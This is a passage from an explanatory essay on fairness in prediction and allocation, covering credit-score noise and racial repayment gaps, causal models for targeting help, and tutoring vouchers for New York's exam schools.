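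They estimated the cost of the noise by modelling a lender that combines the credit score with everything else it knows, using the same Bayesian weighting as the invented college. To measure how risky applicants at the margin of approval are, they used the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas. Regulators examine banks on a fixed schedule, and banks approve more loans in those areas shortly before an examination. The repayment records of these extra borrowers show how often marginal applicants repay.

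The model estimates that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times that for other applicants. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than half of the others. If the scores had been equally precise, approvals of minority applicants would have risen by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap. Nearly half of that rise would have come from fewer rejections of people who were good risks.

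Low-income applicants started from a similar approval rate but would have gained only 0.8 points. More precise scores would reveal good borrowers among them, but also some bad ones whom lenders had been approving. The estimates for this group are also less certain, because the timing of examinations had a weaker effect on lending to them.

Even for minority applicants, the halving is probably more than any reform of credit files could achieve. It assumes that scores are equally precise across groups, but adding more data to credit files would address only part of the accuracy gap. The modelled lender also knows how noisy the score is for each group, whereas American law forbids real lenders from using race to account for this.

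People who are refused credit don't build up a record, so their files stay thin and the next lender knows little about them either. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with fairly low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology firms already do. These loans would widen access and also provide the missing evidence for a better model. But some of the borrowers may default, and somebody has to bear that loss.

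### When repayment itself differs

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. In 2020 the average credit score was 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black borrowers and 47% of White borrowers fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. So, on average, the score understated Black borrowers' risk of falling behind.

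But among people who had no such delinquency in the following four years, Black borrowers' scores had averaged 71 points lower than White borrowers'. Even among those with no late payment at all between 1997 and 2020, Black borrowers' scores were about 13 points lower in 2012. Scores were too high for Black borrowers as a group but too low for the most reliable among them.

Blattner and Nelson's counterfactual removes noise but keeps the lender's existing estimate of each group's average risk. Bakker and colleagues point out that a score that also captured the difference in average repayment would widen the racial gap in scores. A better model with more information could therefore help Black borrowers who repay while lowering the average score of Black borrowers.

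Those differences appear early in adult life. By age 30, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of White Americans have had a debt at least 90 days overdue. Bakker and colleagues find that income and wealth account for at most 10% to 35% of the gaps between groups. Childhood seems to matter a good deal. They compared children whose families moved between counties at different ages, and estimate that growing up in a place accounts for about half of the difference in delinquency between hometowns.

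That supports only some kinds of spending outside the model. Bakker and colleagues cite an experiment in which people received $1,000 a month for three years, with no significant effect on delinquency. They have only suggestive evidence about what in a hometown helps people repay. A lender or government convinced that the barriers lie in childhood would still have to find a programme that removes them.

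### Using a causal model to choose whom to help

A causal model can help with that search because it is meant to predict what happens when someone intervenes. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, who had recently proposed counterfactual fairness, use such a model in *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) to decide who should get help from a limited budget. They argue that correcting predictions often comes too late, since people have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the data.

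Their method looks for the plan with the largest total benefit, but limits how much anyone's outcome under the plan can depend on belonging to a privileged group. For each person,

E[Y(a, plan)] − E[Y(a′, plan)] < τ.

Y is the person's outcome, a is their actual protected attribute and a′ is an alternative. The planner chooses τ, the largest advantage allowed.

In one example, a city can pay for one of two people to move to a neighbourhood with good transport. Over ten years, the move would raise a minority resident's income by $100,000 and a majority resident's by $150,000. The gains differ because employers there discriminate. A city that wants the largest total gain will pay for the majority resident, so the discrimination will also affect who gets the city's help. If the city sets τ below $50,000, it has to help the minority resident instead, and total income is $50,000 lower.

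Kusner and colleagues also tried the method on 345 New York high schools. They imagined the federal government paying for calculus teachers at 25 of them, chosen so that as many students as possible would take the SAT or ACT. Their model allowed students to attend classes at nearby schools, so a teacher at one school could help its neighbours. Without a limit on privilege, all 25 teachers went to schools where most students were white. With a strict limit, they went to schools where most students were Black or Hispanic.

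The exercise illustrates the method and doesn't establish where New York should send teachers. It assumed that no school taught calculus to begin with. The estimated benefits came from existing differences between schools, not from hiring teachers, so calculus could look more effective than it is if the schools that offered it had more money or more ambitious students. The limit also requires estimating how a mostly white school would have done if it had been mostly Black, which raises all the earlier doubts about treating race as a cause.

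In Kusner and colleagues' framework, if a programme helps everyone equally, no way of allocating it can reduce an advantage that comes from group membership. They note that an algorithm can't solve this, and that someone has to design a better programme.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, which examines what a rejected person would have to do to get accepted. They suggest that if this would be harder for her than if she had belonged to another group, changing her circumstances may be a better remedy than changing the model. Suppose a preparation course would get a rejected student into college, but she can't afford it. The college could add points to her score, or someone could pay for the course. If the course teaches maths, paying for it also leaves her better prepared for her degree.

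### Which students to tutor in New York

Faenza, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing the Filtering Effect in Public School Admissions*, studied a case where the admissions rule is almost impossible to change. By law, eight of New York City's most sought-after public high schools admit students on the score of a single test. Half of the students they admit come from 5% of the city's middle schools. A plan to abolish the test failed in the state senate in 2019. Adding points for disadvantaged applicants would invite a lawsuit and wouldn't prepare those students for the work. Faenza and colleagues therefore looked at what the city could do before students take the test.

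In 2016–17, the scores of students whom New York City classed as disadvantaged had much the same distribution as other students' scores, but shifted down by about 49 points. Faenza and colleagues assume that both groups have the same underlying ability and that disadvantage lowers the score. In their main model, disadvantage multiplies the score by a constant, about 0.88 in the New York data. They also assume that a tutoring voucher removes the whole effect, and then work out which disadvantaged students should get the limited number of vouchers.

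Scholarships usually go to the top students, but the model favours students with average results. Suppose a fifth of students are disadvantaged and disadvantage cuts their scores by a tenth. In one of the paper's examples, a disadvantaged student who should rank 36% from the top falls to 47%. By the same formula, one who should rank 4% from the top falls only to about 5%. Scores are crowded near the middle, so many others overtake a student who loses a few points there.

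Announcing this policy would give strong students a reason to do badly on the test that decides who gets a voucher. Faenza and colleagues show that the only fixed rule without this problem gives vouchers to the top students, where they do little good. They suggest a lottery instead, in which students who lose more places in the ranking have better odds. If abilities follow the distribution they assume, students can't gain by underperforming, and most vouchers still go to middle-ranked students.

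Faenza and colleagues report that average performers were also the most affected in an analysis using the real scores and students' own preferences among the schools. But the advice depends on the city's goal. In the model, every student gets a place somewhere, schools run evenly from best to worst, and any loss of rank matters. If the goal is instead to get more disadvantaged students into the eight schools, vouchers should go to students who would otherwise just miss the cut-off. The model's assumptions about tutoring are also optimistic, because tutoring would have to undo years of worse schooling before the test.

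### Costs, budgets and fixed capacity

These studies make a good case that institutions focus too much on their models. Still, expanding access is harder in practice than in a formula. An employment office pays its interviewers every year, while it may pay for a model mostly at the start. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave the difference between fixed and recurring costs to future work, though it could easily reverse a close decision.

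Expansion may also lower quality, if a tutoring scheme has to hire worse tutors. In the tutoring example, with 30 places instead of 20, the average benefit would have to fall from 2 points to almost nothing before the larger scheme did no more good than the smaller one, though the larger scheme would stop being worth the money after a much smaller fall.

The comparison is most useful to somebody who controls both budgets, such as a state education department that pays for early warning systems and counsellors. A data team that controls only the model can use the comparison to make a case to its superiors. Even a bank that controls both budgets may hesitate to pay for fuller credit files, because the people it takes a risk on could borrow from a competitor next time.

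More places don't help every group equally, either. Suppose the invented college expands from 10% to 15% of applicants, with everyone able to take the test. If it ranks them by raw test score, B gets only about 30% of the extra places, because the test is biased against its students. If it uses Bayesian estimates from grades, B gets about 47% of them, and the chance of a place for a B student with a skill of 130 rises from 48% to 62%. Being less selective reduces the harm that noise does to strong students, but does much less about mean bias. Once the college knows about the bias, adding ten points to B's test scores is free, so it should do that before paying for more places.

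Perdomo's ratio is of little use when capacity can't be expanded. A transplant centre, for example, can't order extra kidneys. It can still help people get onto the waiting list sooner, but each kidney that goes to one of them is no longer available to someone else. Similarly, if the college pays for more tests without adding places, every new B student takes another applicant's place. But the class becomes stronger, and by the college's own estimates the newcomers are better than the applicants they displace. Those applicants, like most of the kidney patients who moved down the queue, had been ahead only because others were kept back.
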